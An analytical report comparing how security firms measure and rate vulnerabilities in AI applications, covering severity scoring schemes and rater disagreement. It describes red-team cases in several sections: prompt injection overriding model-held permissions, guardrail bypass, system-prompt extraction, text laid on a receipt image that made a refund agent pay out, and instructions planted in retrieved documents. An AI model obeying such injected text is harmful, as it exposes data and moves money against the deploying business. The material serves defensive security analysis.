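Neither the press release nor either summary gives the number of AI tests. The *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* summary lists 23 services and says that web, external network and internal network tests make up about three-quarters of the work. As a rough guess, the other 20 services would share about 1,900 of the 7,500 engagements, or roughly 95 each over three years. AI testing could be well above that average because demand has grown, or below it because the service is new.

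The 95% confidence interval around 50% runs from about 35% to 65% with 40 tests, and from about 40% to 60% with 100. Both intervals would be wider if several tests were for the same client, since a development team tends to repeat its mistakes.

The web rate of 26% is outside both intervals. It would fall inside only if CyberCX had run fewer than about 17 AI tests, which is unlikely for a service that customers ask about every day. It is therefore fairly certain that the AI rate is higher than the web rate, but "double" is the middle of a wide range. With 40 tests, the true AI rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.5 times the web rate, and even with 100 tests, from 1.5 to 2.3 times.

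Changes in how CyberCX processes its data can matter almost as much as sampling error. Mitchell (2025), in *Key security vulnerabilities revealed in 2025 hack report*, reports severe vulnerabilities in over 80% of the internal networks that CyberCX tested in 2024. The 2026 edition puts the rate for the same year at 72.4%. Between the two editions, CyberCX began splitting engagements that combine several services and reprocessed its older data to match. Splitting would lower the rate, because a severe flaw in one part of an engagement no longer counts against the other parts, but other changes may also have contributed.

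CyberCX says the gap "likely reflects" how quickly organisations adopt AI without the security controls they have for other technologies. According to the report, threat modelling during design and penetration testing before launch are often too slow for AI projects. This explanation is plausible, but the published data don't include how quickly clients built their applications or whether anyone had tested them before. Comparing the AI applications with web applications built just as quickly could test this explanation.

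CyberCX's 50% figure for severe vulnerabilities covers only systems that clients paid it to test, some of them before launch, when there was still time to repair them. It isn't an estimate for AI systems in general, though Shadow AI Watch writes that deploying an AI system without a test means accepting a coin-flip chance of a severe vulnerability.

### The seven weaknesses

The Hack Report describes seven weaknesses that testers commonly find in AI systems. Both summaries list them, but not how often each occurred or how often it was severe.

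The first is leaving authorisation to the model. The developers put the user's identity and permissions into the model's context, the text it reads before it answers, and rely on the model to enforce them. CyberCX's testers could overwrite both with the right prompts. The developers had also given the models more access to backend systems than their tasks required, so a model could perform actions that the user had no right to request. OWASP calls this excessive agency, but a conventional website has the same underlying flaw when it reads the user's role from a form field that the user can edit. The remedy in both cases is to check permissions in the application's own code. The flaw would count as model-specific if flaws were sorted by method of attack, since the attacker needs a prompt. In CyberCX's web tests, broken access control was the largest category in 2025, with 26.0% of severe findings.

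Insecure use of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a new standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, is also mainly a conventional problem. In some MCP set-ups, data can flow both ways between server and client, so developers have to add controls on the client that they used to need only on the server. Many don't, which has led to more authentication problems, a familiar kind of flaw in which software fails to check who is on the other end of a connection.

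Prompt injection, weak guardrails and exposed system prompts are the three model-specific weaknesses. Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to keep a model within set limits. Testers who got past them obtained commercially sensitive information or had the model perform privileged actions. Prompt injection led to stolen or corrupted data. An exposed system prompt shows an attacker how the developer has constrained the model, which may be harmless or the first step of a worse attack. The three weaknesses overlap a good deal, since a single prompt can inject an instruction, defeat a guardrail and reveal the system prompt. A tester might record that as one finding or three, which would change a breakdown by type of flaw but not the proportion of tests with a severe finding.

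*Agentic AI and Security* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that any AI that may encounter untrusted input is vulnerable to prompt injection. If he is right, testers could report an injection in nearly every AI test, and the 50% would depend largely on what the model could reach after a successful injection and the severity testers assigned to the result.

Missing content filters and bias are not strictly security weaknesses, because they can hurt people and embarrass the company but don't let an attacker in. Testers got general-purpose models to produce profanity and hate speech in applications built for specialised tasks. They also found outputs that reflected bias about gender, race, age and disability or confirmed what the user already assumed. CyberCX describes a severe finding as one through which someone could have hacked the organisation, so testers presumably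 rate most of these problems medium or lower. If they don't, the comparison with web tests is uneven, because a web test doesn't look for such problems. If a fifth of the AI tests with a severe finding had nothing worse than an offensive or biased answer, the rate for security weaknesses alone would be 40%.

CyberCX publishes root causes only for severe findings across all its services combined. According to Shadow AI Watch, 33.4% of these come from poor configuration or missing patches, 32.1% from weak control over accounts and access, 21.1% from the way applications are designed and built, and 10.9% from poor protection of data. Neither summary has a breakdown for AI tests. The combined shares are a poor substitute because network and web tests dominate them.

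SQL injection, the most common flaw in Cobalt's LLM tests in 2024, is not among the seven. Yet it made up about 6% of the severe findings in CyberCX's 2025 web tests, where injection flaws accounted for 18.9% of severe findings and 30.8% of those were SQL injections. Perhaps Vedeneev's section leaves out flaws that readers already know from web tests. Or, when CyberCX splits a combined engagement, it may file an SQL injection under the web test even if the application also contains a model. In that case, the 50% excludes some of the conventional flaws in AI applications, and the proportion of applications with a severe flaw of any kind would be higher.

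## BreachLock's first set of AI tests

Unlike CyberCX, the New York penetration testing firm BreachLock publishes a breakdown of its AI findings by type. But the breakdown has no category for conventional flaws such as SQL injection, so they would not appear in it even if testers found them often.

BreachLock's *Penetration Testing Intelligence Report* (2026) came out in July and covers 531,770 findings from 4,970 tests over twelve months. It is the firm's fifth annual edition and the first to treat AI tests as a separate category. Critical and high-severity findings made up 12.7% of the AI findings. The founder, Seemant Sehgal, says this rate is higher than for anything else the firm tests, but adds that "the sample is early".

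### The size of the AI sample

BreachLock doesn't give the number of AI tests, but a chart divides all its tests among seven types. The smallest slice, at 2%, is almost certainly AI, the only type labeled "emerging". That would be about 100 tests, or between 75 and 124 allowing for rounding.

The AI category probably leaves out many tests of applications that contain a model. Healthcare clients account for about 5% of BreachLock's tests, and 30% of those tests included AI-powered clinical systems. That comes to about 75 tests in one industry, compared with about 100 AI tests across all industries. Most of the 75 were probably web or API tests of products that contain a model, so their findings would count as web or API findings.

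### What the 12.7% is a share of

BreachLock's average test has 107 findings, and about one of them is critical or high severity. Critical or high findings therefore make up about 1% of findings across all tests, and their share in AI tests is roughly 14 times as high. The same ratio for Cobalt is only 2.7.

The ratio is so large mainly because BreachLock's other tests produce long lists of minor findings. More than half of all its findings are encryption problems, such as expired certificates. The firm also seems to count the same flaw once for each machine. It lists 1,715 cases of Windows file sharing that doesn't require signed messages. This flaw is typically found inside a company's network, and BreachLock can't have run more than about 700 internal network tests. A hundred badly configured machines can therefore produce a hundred findings, whereas an AI test usually covers a single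 application. CyberCX's tests average about ten findings each.

BreachLock's total also includes informational findings, which record facts that could help an attacker, such as an open port. According to a note, the manufacturing chart excludes these findings. The charts for other industries evidently do too, because they show serious shares of 23% to 33%. The 12.7% for AI must include them. If it didn't, AI could not have the highest serious share of any type of test, because an industry average of at least 23% means that at least one type must reach 23%.

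This choice strongly affects BreachLock's figures. In the previous edition, the *Penetration Testing Intelligence Report* (2025), 45% of all findings were critical or high. Clients' security can't have improved enough in a year to cut that share to 1%, so BreachLock must have changed what it counts. For the same reason, comparing the 12.7% with Cobalt's 12% for all tests or 32% for LLM tests means little.

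BreachLock reports the number of serious findings per test only for all tests combined. About one in eight AI findings (12.7%) is serious. If the AI tests averaged eight findings, they would have about one serious finding each, the same as BreachLock's average test. If they averaged 20, they would have about two and a half. So although the share of findings that are serious is 14 times as high for AI tests, the number of serious flaws found per test may be the same.

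The AI tests also can't be compared with web tests alone, because BreachLock gives only the critical rate for web tests, 0.10%, and only the combined rate of critical and high findings for AI tests. In a press release, BreachLock (2026) says that cloud environments had the highest concentration of severe risk, with a critical rate of 1.34%. If that ranking includes AI tests, fewer than 1.34% of AI findings were critical, and about nine in ten of those rated critical or high were high.

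### What counts toward the 100%

BreachLock reported that 100% of the AI applications it tested contained vulnerabilities from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Security Magazine's *AI Applications Contain Security Vulnerabilities, According to Report* (2026) opens with this figure, and Lagonsin's *BreachLock report flags AI, cloud & web logic risks* (2026) calls it one of the clearest findings. Neither article gives the number of applications tested.

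The main problem with the claim is that it has no minimum severity. Since 87% of the AI findings were below high severity, an application could qualify with a single minor flaw. The sample size is less of a problem. If about 100 applications all qualified, the true share among similar applications is very likely above 97%.

An AI application could also count toward BreachLock's "100% of AI applications" with almost any kind of flaw. BreachLock's chart of AI findings has ten categories, all from the OWASP list for LLMs, and they add up to 100%. If the chart covers every finding, BreachLock gave each one an LLM label, and the 100% figure means only that every AI test had at least one finding. That would be unremarkable for a firm that averages 107 findings per test. BreachLock's industry charts sort findings into the ten categories of OWASP's web list in the same way, so the firm could probably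 make the same claim about web applications.

A list of ten broad categories also makes a high figure likely even when no single category is very common. The highest share of applications affected by any one category in BreachLock's table is 42%, but if the categories occurred independently, about 94% of applications would have at least one. BreachLock also interprets the categories broadly. Its *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs in 2025* illustrates one LLM risk with a finance application that approves fraudulent transactions because of weak authentication. Its *LLM Pentesting* recommends the OWASP list as a starting point for tests, and testers who work from a list will tend to find the problems on it.

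BreachLock found at least one flaw in 100% of the AI applications it tested. It compares this with its average of about one serious finding per engagement and concludes that developers aren't testing AI applications for security before release. But the first figure is the share of applications with a flaw of any severity, and the second is an average number of serious findings, so comparing them doesn't show whether AI applications are less secure. BreachLock also doesn't say how many of the applications were already in production when it tested them.

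### Shares of findings and shares of applications

The chart of AI findings and the table of affected applications give quite different pictures.

| Category | Share of AI findings | Share of AI applications |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 28% | 42% |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 18% | 37% |
| Excessive Agency | 15% | 24% |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 12% | 14% |
| System Prompt Leakage | 8% | 10% |
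| Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 6% | 22% |
| Improper Output Handling | 5% or less | 42% |
| Misinformation | 5% or less | 19% |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 5% or less | 12% |
| Unbounded Consumption | 5% or less | 9% |

The percentages in the two columns can differ without contradiction because one application can have several findings. But BreachLock also uses the first column's figures as shares of applications. In the text next to the chart, it reports prompt injection in 28% of tested applications and excessive agency in 15%. BreachLock's *Security by the Numbers* (2026), the press release and both news articles also give 28% as the share of applications with prompt injection.

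The 28% is almost certainly a share of findings rather than applications. The chart's axis is labelled as a percentage of total findings, and its ten figures add up to 100%. Shares of applications would add up to more than 100%, because BreachLock says that every application had flaws in "multiple" categories.

The mistake makes prompt injection look rarer than it probably is. A reader of the press release would conclude that 72% of the applications withstood it, which is hard to believe because BreachLock itself says the flaw has no complete technical fix.

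The table of applications also has inconsistencies. It lists prompt injection at 42%, with system prompt extraction as one of the examples, but under System Prompt Leakage it lists 10% of applications that "had prompt injection findings, including system prompt extraction". A document with hidden instructions, planted in the database that the model searches, appears under both Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (22%) and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (12%). The example for Data and Model Poisoning is the reconstruction of training data, which takes data out of a model rather than putting bad data in. For excessive agency, the text gives 15% and the table gives 24%, although both describe the same combination of access to files, email, databases and outside APIs.

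The chart, the table or both are probably wrong or cover only part of the tests, because together they imply that the findings were spread very unevenly. Improper output handling affected 42% of applications but made up at most 5% of findings, so there must have been about eight or more findings per application on average. Data and model poisoning made up 12% of findings and affected 14% of applications, so each affected application would have had about seven such findings on average. Testers would more likely report such a flaw once or twice per application.

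Other parts of the report also suggest that BreachLock didn't check its figures carefully. For each of technology, finance, retail and healthcare, the 2026 edition gives the same severity percentages as the 2025 edition, and the same ten percentages for types of flaw. A new year of tests could not produce these 56 matching numbers by chance. Both editions also say that 30% of healthcare tests included AI systems. The other AI percentages are new, but they can't support any argument that depends on a difference of a few percentage points.

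### Conventional flaws under LLM headings

The examples in BreachLock's table of applications show that it filed conventional flaws under at least five of the ten headings. It files similar flaws under other names when it finds them in web or API tests.

| Flaw | Heading in AI tests | Heading in web or API tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | Improper Output Handling | Injection |
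| Missing checks on who may see a document or record | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Broken Access Control |
| Server-side request forgery | Prompt Injection | Broken Access Control |
| No limit on the number of requests | Unbounded Consumption | Unrestricted Resource Consumption |

BreachLock's examples under the fifth heading, Misinformation, include missing security headers. Security headers are instructions a server sends to the browser, such as to refuse scripts from unknown sites. They don't affect whether a model's statements are true, and in a web test, missing headers would be an ordinary configuration problem.

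Server-side request forgery is harder to classify. In this attack, someone outside a network gets a server inside it to send a request for them. In one engagement, BreachLock's testers combined it with prompt injection to reach resources on the client's internal network through functions the model could call. Presumably their prompt led the model to call a function with an internal address, and the server fetched whatever was there. The attack began with a prompt, but the developer could have stopped it by restricting the addresses that the function accepts, as in a web application. Classifying the whole chain as Prompt Injection obscures the fact that part of it has a reliable fix.

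Practitioners differ on which issues are specific to LLMs. Redfox Security's *LLM API Pentesting* counts authentication, rate limiting, output handling and tool integrations as ordinary API security. It classes unbounded consumption as LLM-specific, along with prompt injection and excessive agency, although a missing rate limit is a common cause of unbounded consumption.

If BreachLock's table is right, a large minority of the applications had at least one conventional flaw. Improper Output Handling affected 42% of them, and all three examples under that heading are ways of getting unsafe content onto a web page. Sensitive Information Disclosure, where the examples are broken access control and poor input validation, affected 37%, so the conclusion holds even if flaws involving model-generated content aren't counted as conventional. The true share could be much higher than either figure,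 because the table doesn't show how many applications had both problems.

How many of the findings are conventional is much less certain. The five headings that include conventional examples make up between 54% and 57% of the AI findings, but BreachLock doesn't say how many findings under each heading are conventional. Most of those under Prompt Injection probably aren't. The conventional share could be anything from a few percent to about 57%, or higher if excessive agency counts as an ordinary problem of excessive permissions. BreachLock's data therefore neither support nor contradict the result of Cobalt's 2024 tests, in which about half or more of the findings had conventional labels.

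SQL injection, the most common flaw in those Cobalt tests, is missing from BreachLock's chapters on AI, but that doesn't mean testers found none. A tester who found a SQL injection flaw in an AI application would have had to file it under an LLM heading, count it in a separate web test or leave it out of the chart.

Excluding conventional flaws can greatly increase prompt injection's share of findings. In Cobalt's 2024 data, that share was 11.5%. If half of the findings had conventional labels and Cobalt had excluded them, the share would have risen to 23% without any change in the applications, closing most of the gap with BreachLock's 28%.

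BreachLock's own two editions differ in the same way. The 2025 edition has a chapter on LLM tests, without percentages, which sorts the flaws by OWASP's list for web applications. Prompt injection comes under Injection, weak API authentication under Broken Access Control, and badly set rate limits under Security Misconfiguration. BreachLock concluded that "traditional web application security risks have direct analogs in LLM environments". A year later, it described prompt injection, excessive agency and manipulated vector databases as having "no direct analogy in traditional application security testing", though in the same report it also called prompt injection the AI equivalent of SQL injection. Applications can't have changed that much in a year, but the firm had switched from one list to the other, and under each list all the flaws appear to be of one kind.

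Giving each finding two labels, as Cobalt does in its sample finding, would avoid the problem.

### The web application chart

BreachLock also publishes a chart of web application flaws, in which broken access control leads with 27%. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 28% for prompt injection in the AI chart, because the web chart covers only high and critical findings, while the AI chart covers all findings. Only 12.7% of the AI findings were serious, so prompt injection could account for all of the serious ones or none. BreachLock calls prompt injection the "most impactful" AI finding, but its published figures don't show how severe the prompt injections were.

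The same change of denominator affects the web application trend in BreachLock's press release. Insecure design, which includes flaws in business logic such as skipping an approval step, is reported as rising from 8% to 16%. But the 8% is a share of all web findings in the 2025 edition, and the 16% is a share of only the serious ones in 2026. If testers rate these flaws serious more often than other flaws, the share could double with no change in the applications.

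The share of injection flaws fell from 22% to 8% over the same period. The new denominator is less likely to explain this drop, because testers usually rate SQL injection as serious, so the change should have raised the share. The new AI category may have contributed a little, since prompt injection counted as Injection in 2025 and now has its own category.

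## How severity is rated and why the firms' rates differ

Kroll's 80% figure for prompt injection, from *AI Security Testing Services*, includes medium ratings and Cobalt's 34.4% doesn't, so the two can't be compared directly. If another 45.6% of Cobalt's prompt injections were rated medium, its figure would also be 80% when counted the same way. Kroll's 80% could also consist entirely of medium ratings.

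Kroll also states that 92% of its AI assessments found a prompt injection. The figure dates from September 2024, when Kroll gave it in a webinar, after eight months of LLM testing, as a share of assessments "with LLM findings". This excludes assessments in which the testers found no LLM flaw, so the share of all assessments may be lower. Kroll added that 38% had several prompt injections. It doesn't give the number of assessments. The smallest number that fits both percentages is 13, with 12 and 5 of them affected, but the real number may well be larger.

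The practice has grown since. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports over 100 assessments with generative AI components in 2025 alone, but it gives no new percentages and says only that assessments "frequently" found a prompt injection.

### Two ways to reach a rating

Cobalt's testers score each finding by multiplying its likelihood by its impact. The highest possible score is 25, which implies a scale of 1 to 5 for each factor. A score of 25 is critical, 16 to 24 is high, 5 to 15 is medium, 2 to 4 is low and 1 is informational. Since 3 × 5 is 15, a finding is rated high or critical only if both factors are at least 4. Likelihood depends on how much skill the attack takes, how easy it is and whether anyone has published an exploit. Impact includes lost money and reputation as well as stolen data.

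A prompt injection often takes no more than typing a sentence, so a tester can easily score its likelihood as 5. With that score, even the mildest impact gives a medium rating, and an impact of 4 gives a high one. The rating then depends almost entirely on what the tester thinks an attacker could make the model do. Kroll doesn't explain its scale, but if it is similar, "high or medium" would include every injection that is easy to carry out.

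The other common method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the industry body FIRST maintains. The current version is 4.0 (FIRST, 2023), but Cobalt uses 3.1. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) also chose 3.1 in *LLM in the Middle* because it was still the most widely used version. Neither version has a metric specific to language models.

In version 3.1, the rater picks a value for each of eight metrics. Four describe the attack: where it can come from (AV), how complex it is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a victim has to do something (UI). Three describe the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The eighth, Scope, records whether the damage reaches beyond the security authority of the flawed component. If it doesn't, the score is

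6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI,

rounded up to one decimal place. C, I and A are each 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. If all three are 0, the whole score is 0. Scores from 4.0 are medium, from 7.0 high and from 9.0 critical.

CVSS measures technical severity rather than risk. FIRST tells users to consider monetary losses separately, as Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) explain in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. Cobalt announced in 2025 that all new findings would get both a CVSS score and a risk rating, and acknowledged "ongoing debates" about which method is right (*Introducing CVSS Scores and More Pentest Reporting Enhancements*).

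### The same injection in a chatbot and a refund agent

One of Kroll's clients, a retailer, lets customers request a refund by uploading a picture of the receipt. A model checks the purchase against the company's records and pays automatically unless something looks wrong, in which case it passes the case to a person. Kroll's testers laid text over the image of an invoice, and the agent approved the refund immediately instead of sending it for review.

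Suppose the same kind of instruction makes a shop's chatbot ignore its developer's rules. The chatbot has no tools, so it can only give a wrong or unsuitable answer. Kroll doesn't publish a rating for the refund agent, and the chatbot is invented. The scores below follow from the two schemes' rules, with likelihood and impact values chosen for illustration. The attacker needs a customer account unless the table says otherwise.

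| Case | Likelihood × impact | CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | 5 × 2 = 10, medium | 4.3, medium |
| Refund agent | 5 × 4 = 20, high | 6.5, medium |
| Refund agent, no account needed | 5 × 4 = 20, high | 7.5, high |
| Refund agent, payment system counted as outside the agent's scope | 5 × 4 = 20, high | 7.7, high |
| Refund agent, injection works only occasionally | 3 × 4 = 12, medium | 5.3, medium |
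| Chatbot, planted instruction reaches other customers | 4 × 4 = 16, high | 3.5, low, or 5.7, medium |

For the refund agent in the second row, the loss of integrity contributes 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 and the ease of the attack contributes 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84. CVSS rounds the sum up to 6.5. So the first scheme puts the chatbot and the refund agent on opposite sides of its threshold for serious findings, while CVSS rates both medium, partly because it doesn't count financial loss. But CVSS rates the agent high if the rater thinks that an attacker needs no account or that the payment system is a separate component.

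The chatbot's score is no more stable. Moia and colleagues gave most jailbreaks a high integrity loss and low losses of confidentiality and availability, because the attacker can then make the model behave as they wish. Rating the chatbot the same way gives a score of 7.6, which is higher than the score for the agent that gives away money, even though the chatbot can only talk.

Repeatability also affects the rating. Under CVSS, an attack has low complexity only if the attacker can expect to repeat it successfully, so an injection that works one time in ten would probably be rated high complexity. Cobalt's testers could lower their likelihood rating for the same reason. But an attacker who tries that injection 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. With the refund agent, failed attempts may go to a human reviewer, who might notice the strange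 text. A tester could reasonably rate the flaw medium if "likelihood" means the chance that a single attempt succeeds, or high if it means the chance that a determined attacker eventually succeeds.

The effect on other users is even harder to rate consistently. In another of Kroll's cases, testers got past the filter of an online pharmacy's question-answering system and made it give inaccurate drug information. The danger is small if only the attacker sees the answer, but someone else could take the wrong dose if the attacker can plant the instruction in a document that the system retrieves. Yet CVSS can give the planted version a lower score, because the victim has to ask a question first. In the last row of the table, this lowers the score from 4.3 to 3.5. The score rises to 5.7 only if the rater also decides that the loss of integrity is high.

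Chaining flaws together affects both their rating and the number of findings. Kroll writes that combining a prompt injection with another flaw can turn it from a lower risk into a potentially serious one. One client's health insurance app produces a personalised brochure, and the testers got malicious code into it that could be used to steal health data. Suppose the injection and the missing check on the output would each be rated medium alone but high together. A tester could report one high finding, two high findings or two medium ones. If the report also had six minor findings, the serious share would be 14%, 25% or 0% respectively.

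The client's risk tolerance can also change a rating. Kroll examined a telephone agent that verifies callers by asking about their past transactions and can then reset their passwords. A successful injection could expose those transactions and lead to an account takeover. Kroll nevertheless judged the design in line with the client's risk tolerance, because human agents had used the same procedure for years. Testers can factor that tolerance into a rating based on business impact, but not into a CVSS base score.

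### The same threats under both schemes

Moia and colleagues rated each threat in a list of threats to LLM systems under both CVSS 3.1 and OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology, on which Cobalt bases its own scheme. For each threat, they imagined a vulnerable system and a way to attack it. Of the 52 threats in their table, 15 are high and none are critical under CVSS, while 19 are high and 6 are critical under OWASP's method. High and critical threats together make up 29% of the table under CVSS and 48% under OWASP's method.

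These threats come from the research literature, not from tests. The researchers describe their scores as interpretations, and they left business impact out of the OWASP ratings. Still, the choice of scheme alone changed the share of threats rated serious by a factor of 1.7. Neither scheme is always stricter, since two of the jailbreaks are rated high under CVSS but only medium under OWASP's method.

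Average CVSS scores for prompt injection can be lower still. *SkillVetBench* (2026), a benchmark of security risks in add-on skills for AI agents, gives prompt injection a mean CVSS 4.0 score of 3.57, in the low band. Command injection, a conventional flaw that lets an attacker run system commands, has a mean of 4.16.

### A scoring system for AI agents

OWASP is developing a scheme for AI agents, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Its project lead announced version 0.8 in March (Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The idea is that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw more dangerous. The score starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score, B, and moves it part of the way to 10:

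AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F/10) × T] × M.

F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is normally 0.97 and depends on whether an exploit exists. M is 1 unless the assessor can show that protections work, in which case it can be as low as 0.67.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goal of a long-running assistant with no relevant tools until it gives inaccurate results. Its CVSS score is 2.1 and F is 6.5, which gives a final score of 7.1 and raises the rating from low to high. In another example, an attacker injects instructions into an internet-facing agent that can generate code and reach internal systems. Its score rises from 9.4 to 9.9. The first score rises far more because the formula adds part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, and that gap is larger when the CVSS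 score is low.

A small change in scoring would also lower the assistant's high rating. If the assessor scored one of the ten factors half a point lower, the score would be 6.7, which is medium. With partial protections, it would be 5.9. AIVSS raises the score when a model's behaviour is unpredictable, whereas CVSS lowers it when an attack works only sometimes.

Six of OWASP's ten worked examples are high or critical under CVSS 4.0, and all ten are under AIVSS. A testing firm that switched to AIVSS would probably report a larger share of findings in LLM applications as serious, even if the applications had not changed. OWASP warns that AIVSS scores and CVSS base scores are not directly comparable and that nobody should average them.

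### How much raters disagree

People often rate the same flaw differently even when they use the same scheme. The most detailed evidence comes from a survey by Wunder and colleagues of 196 people who use CVSS at work. Each participant rated four of eight vulnerabilities from written descriptions. The researchers chose common types of flaw and looked at metrics that experienced raters had called problematic.

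For stored cross-site scripting, 58% of participants said that the attack requires a victim to do something. That is the correct answer according to FIRST's examples, because the victim has to visit the page. The agreement coefficient was 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement. Participants found Scope just as difficult, and one compared asking ten people about it to tossing ten coins. For each of the five flaws that the researchers used to study Scope, including an SQL injection, about 60% chose one value and 40% the other.

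Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity level. The share who changed their rating ranged from about a third for a server that reveals its software version to more than half for a missing protection on cookies. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 27 went up and 24 went down.

Years of working with CVSS had no measurable effect on accuracy, although people who consulted the documentation did better. An earlier study of 73 participants by Allodi and colleagues had found that accuracy rose with experience. Wunder and colleagues also summarise a survey by Holm and Afridi of 384 people who used an older version of CVSS, in which 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database.

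These studies may overstate the disagreement in paid tests. Participants saw only short descriptions, whereas a tester can try the attack on the application itself. Also, 55% of the participants said that colleagues at their workplace often or always check ratings before a client sees them.

Random disagreement about severity makes the gap between LLM tests and other tests look smaller if it is equally common in both. If s is the true share of serious findings and raters misclassify a fraction e of both serious and non-serious findings, the reported share is s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e. With an error rate of 10%, true shares of 12% and 32% would be reported as about 20% and 36%, and the ratio between them would fall from 2.7 to 1.8. Random disagreement could create a gap only if ratings were much less reliable in LLM tests. For a true share of 12% to be reported as 32%, testers would have to misclassify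 about 26% of LLM findings while making no such errors in other tests.

A consistent tendency to rate LLM findings too high could more easily create a gap. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows how such a tendency can arise, though its raters were language models. The study gave eight models 240 reports of software flaws, each with a CVSS rating agreed between the vendor and the person who reported the flaw. With the best prompts, the models got the severity level right about half the time. In every set-up, the models overrated at least 45% of the reports, and with an example in the prompt, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

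The models tended to treat what a flaw "could lead to" as something the report had demonstrated. Feng and colleagues point out that a high score needs only one plausible route to serious damage, while a low score requires that no worse route exists. A human tester faces the same problem with a chatbot, because it is hard to prove that no wording would get it to do something worse. But neither this study nor Wunder's had several people rate the same prompt injection, so it is unknown how much human testers overrate such findings.

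### Whether an unsuitable answer is a security finding

Before rating an unsuitable answer, testers have to decide whether it belongs in the report. Cobalt labels the AI tutor's discussion of human reproduction with schoolchildren as prompt injection, but describes the impact as an "AI safety concern". Its table defines security of AI as protecting the system from attack, including prompt injection, and AI safety as preventing harmful, biased or false output. The tutor case fits both definitions, because the testers used an attack technique to produce harmful content.

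The case was worth reporting because an outsider got past a limit the developer had set. A client that sells software to schools would want to know, and the same method might work on a later version of the tutor with access to pupils' records. Kroll evidently sees checking for such behaviour as part of its job too. The first problem it describes in the health insurance app is that the chatbot went beyond its permitted subject, and for another retailer it is checking before launch that a chatbot won't go off topic.

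However, the testers obtained no data, and Cobalt does not report that any other pupil saw the conversation. If the rater finds no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, the CVSS score is 0. If the rater counts the broken rule as a low loss of integrity, the score is 4.3 for a logged-in user, the same as for the chatbot in the table. Cobalt's main scheme includes reputation, so an embarrassing answer from a product for children could even be rated high.

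Testers of conventional software similarly disagree about weaknesses that do no harm by themselves. Wunder and colleagues included two in their study, a revealed software version and a missing cookie protection. Several participants objected that these weren't vulnerabilities, yet fewer than 10% gave either one a severity of "none". One participant chose an obviously wrong value for a metric to force the score down to low. Testers may also rate a chatbot that goes off topic by choosing the severity first and then picking metric values to match.

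Counting unsuitable answers with no further consequences as findings can raise or lower the serious share. Suppose 32 of 100 LLM findings are serious and 10 are answers of this kind. Removing those 10 raises the serious share to 36% if all of them were rated medium or lower, and lowers it to 24% if all were rated high. Cobalt doesn't publish how many such findings it has, or how its testers rated the tutor finding. Listing these findings separately would be better than leaving them out, since clients want to hear about them.

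### The four firms' figures compared

| Firm | What the percentage counts | Ratings included | LLM or AI figure | Comparison figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Findings | High, critical | 32% | 12%, all tests | 2.7 |
| CyberCX | Tests with at least one such finding | High, critical | 50% | 26%, web tests | 1.9 |
| BreachLock | Findings, including informational ones | High, critical | 12.7% | About 1%, all tests | About 14 |
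| Kroll | Prompt injections only | Medium, high | 80% | None | None |

Differences in definitions alone could explain all the variation in the LLM column. Kroll's figure could reach 80% with enough medium ratings. CyberCX's 50% is compatible with a share of serious findings close to Cobalt's. BreachLock's 12.7% would become 32% if about 60% of its AI findings were informational and the firm excluded them. So the three firms that rate findings high or critical could have tested equally insecure applications or very different ones, since the table doesn't show whether a finding rated "high" by one firm would be rated "high" by another.

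Definitions can also explain most of the difference between the firms' ratios, because BreachLock's other tests produce many minor findings and CyberCX counts tests rather than findings.

The gap within each firm is harder to explain by differences in grading, since a firm presumably uses the same grades for all its tests. Scope could explain part of Cobalt's gap, as the example of 3 serious findings out of 25 showed. Overrated prompt injections could explain very little of it, because about 31% of Cobalt's other LLM findings are also rated serious.

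Inflated severity ratings could easily explain part of each firm's gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it. For them to explain Cobalt's whole gap, testers would have to have overrated 20 of every 32 serious LLM findings, including many conventional flaws. For them to explain CyberCX's, almost half of the AI tests with a severe finding would have to contain nothing that deserved the rating. Across all CyberCX's services, a test with any severe finding has about three on average, so testers would usually have to have overrated more than one finding in each of those tests.

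Cobalt could measure part of this effect with data it already has. Since 2025 its new findings have had both a likelihood-and-impact rating and a CVSS score, so it could publish the share of findings rated serious in LLM tests and in web tests under each system. If the gap between the two kinds of test were much smaller under CVSS, a good part of it would come from how testers judge likelihood and business impact.

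## Why serious LLM findings are fixed less often

The Cyentia Institute analysed Cobalt's data for the 2025 edition and found that clients had fixed 21% of the serious findings from LLM tests, the lowest rate for any type of test. SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025) gives rates of over 75% for APIs and 68% for cloud systems. SecurityCareers.help gives 75.5% for APIs and 73.5% for web applications. A year later, the LLM rate had risen by 17 percentage points but was still the lowest.

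| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Serious LLM findings fixed | 21% | 38.4% |
| Serious API findings fixed | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| All serious findings fixed | 69% | 86% for the "typical organization" |
| Findings of any severity fixed | 48% | 52% |
| Time to resolve serious LLM findings | 19 days | 36 days |

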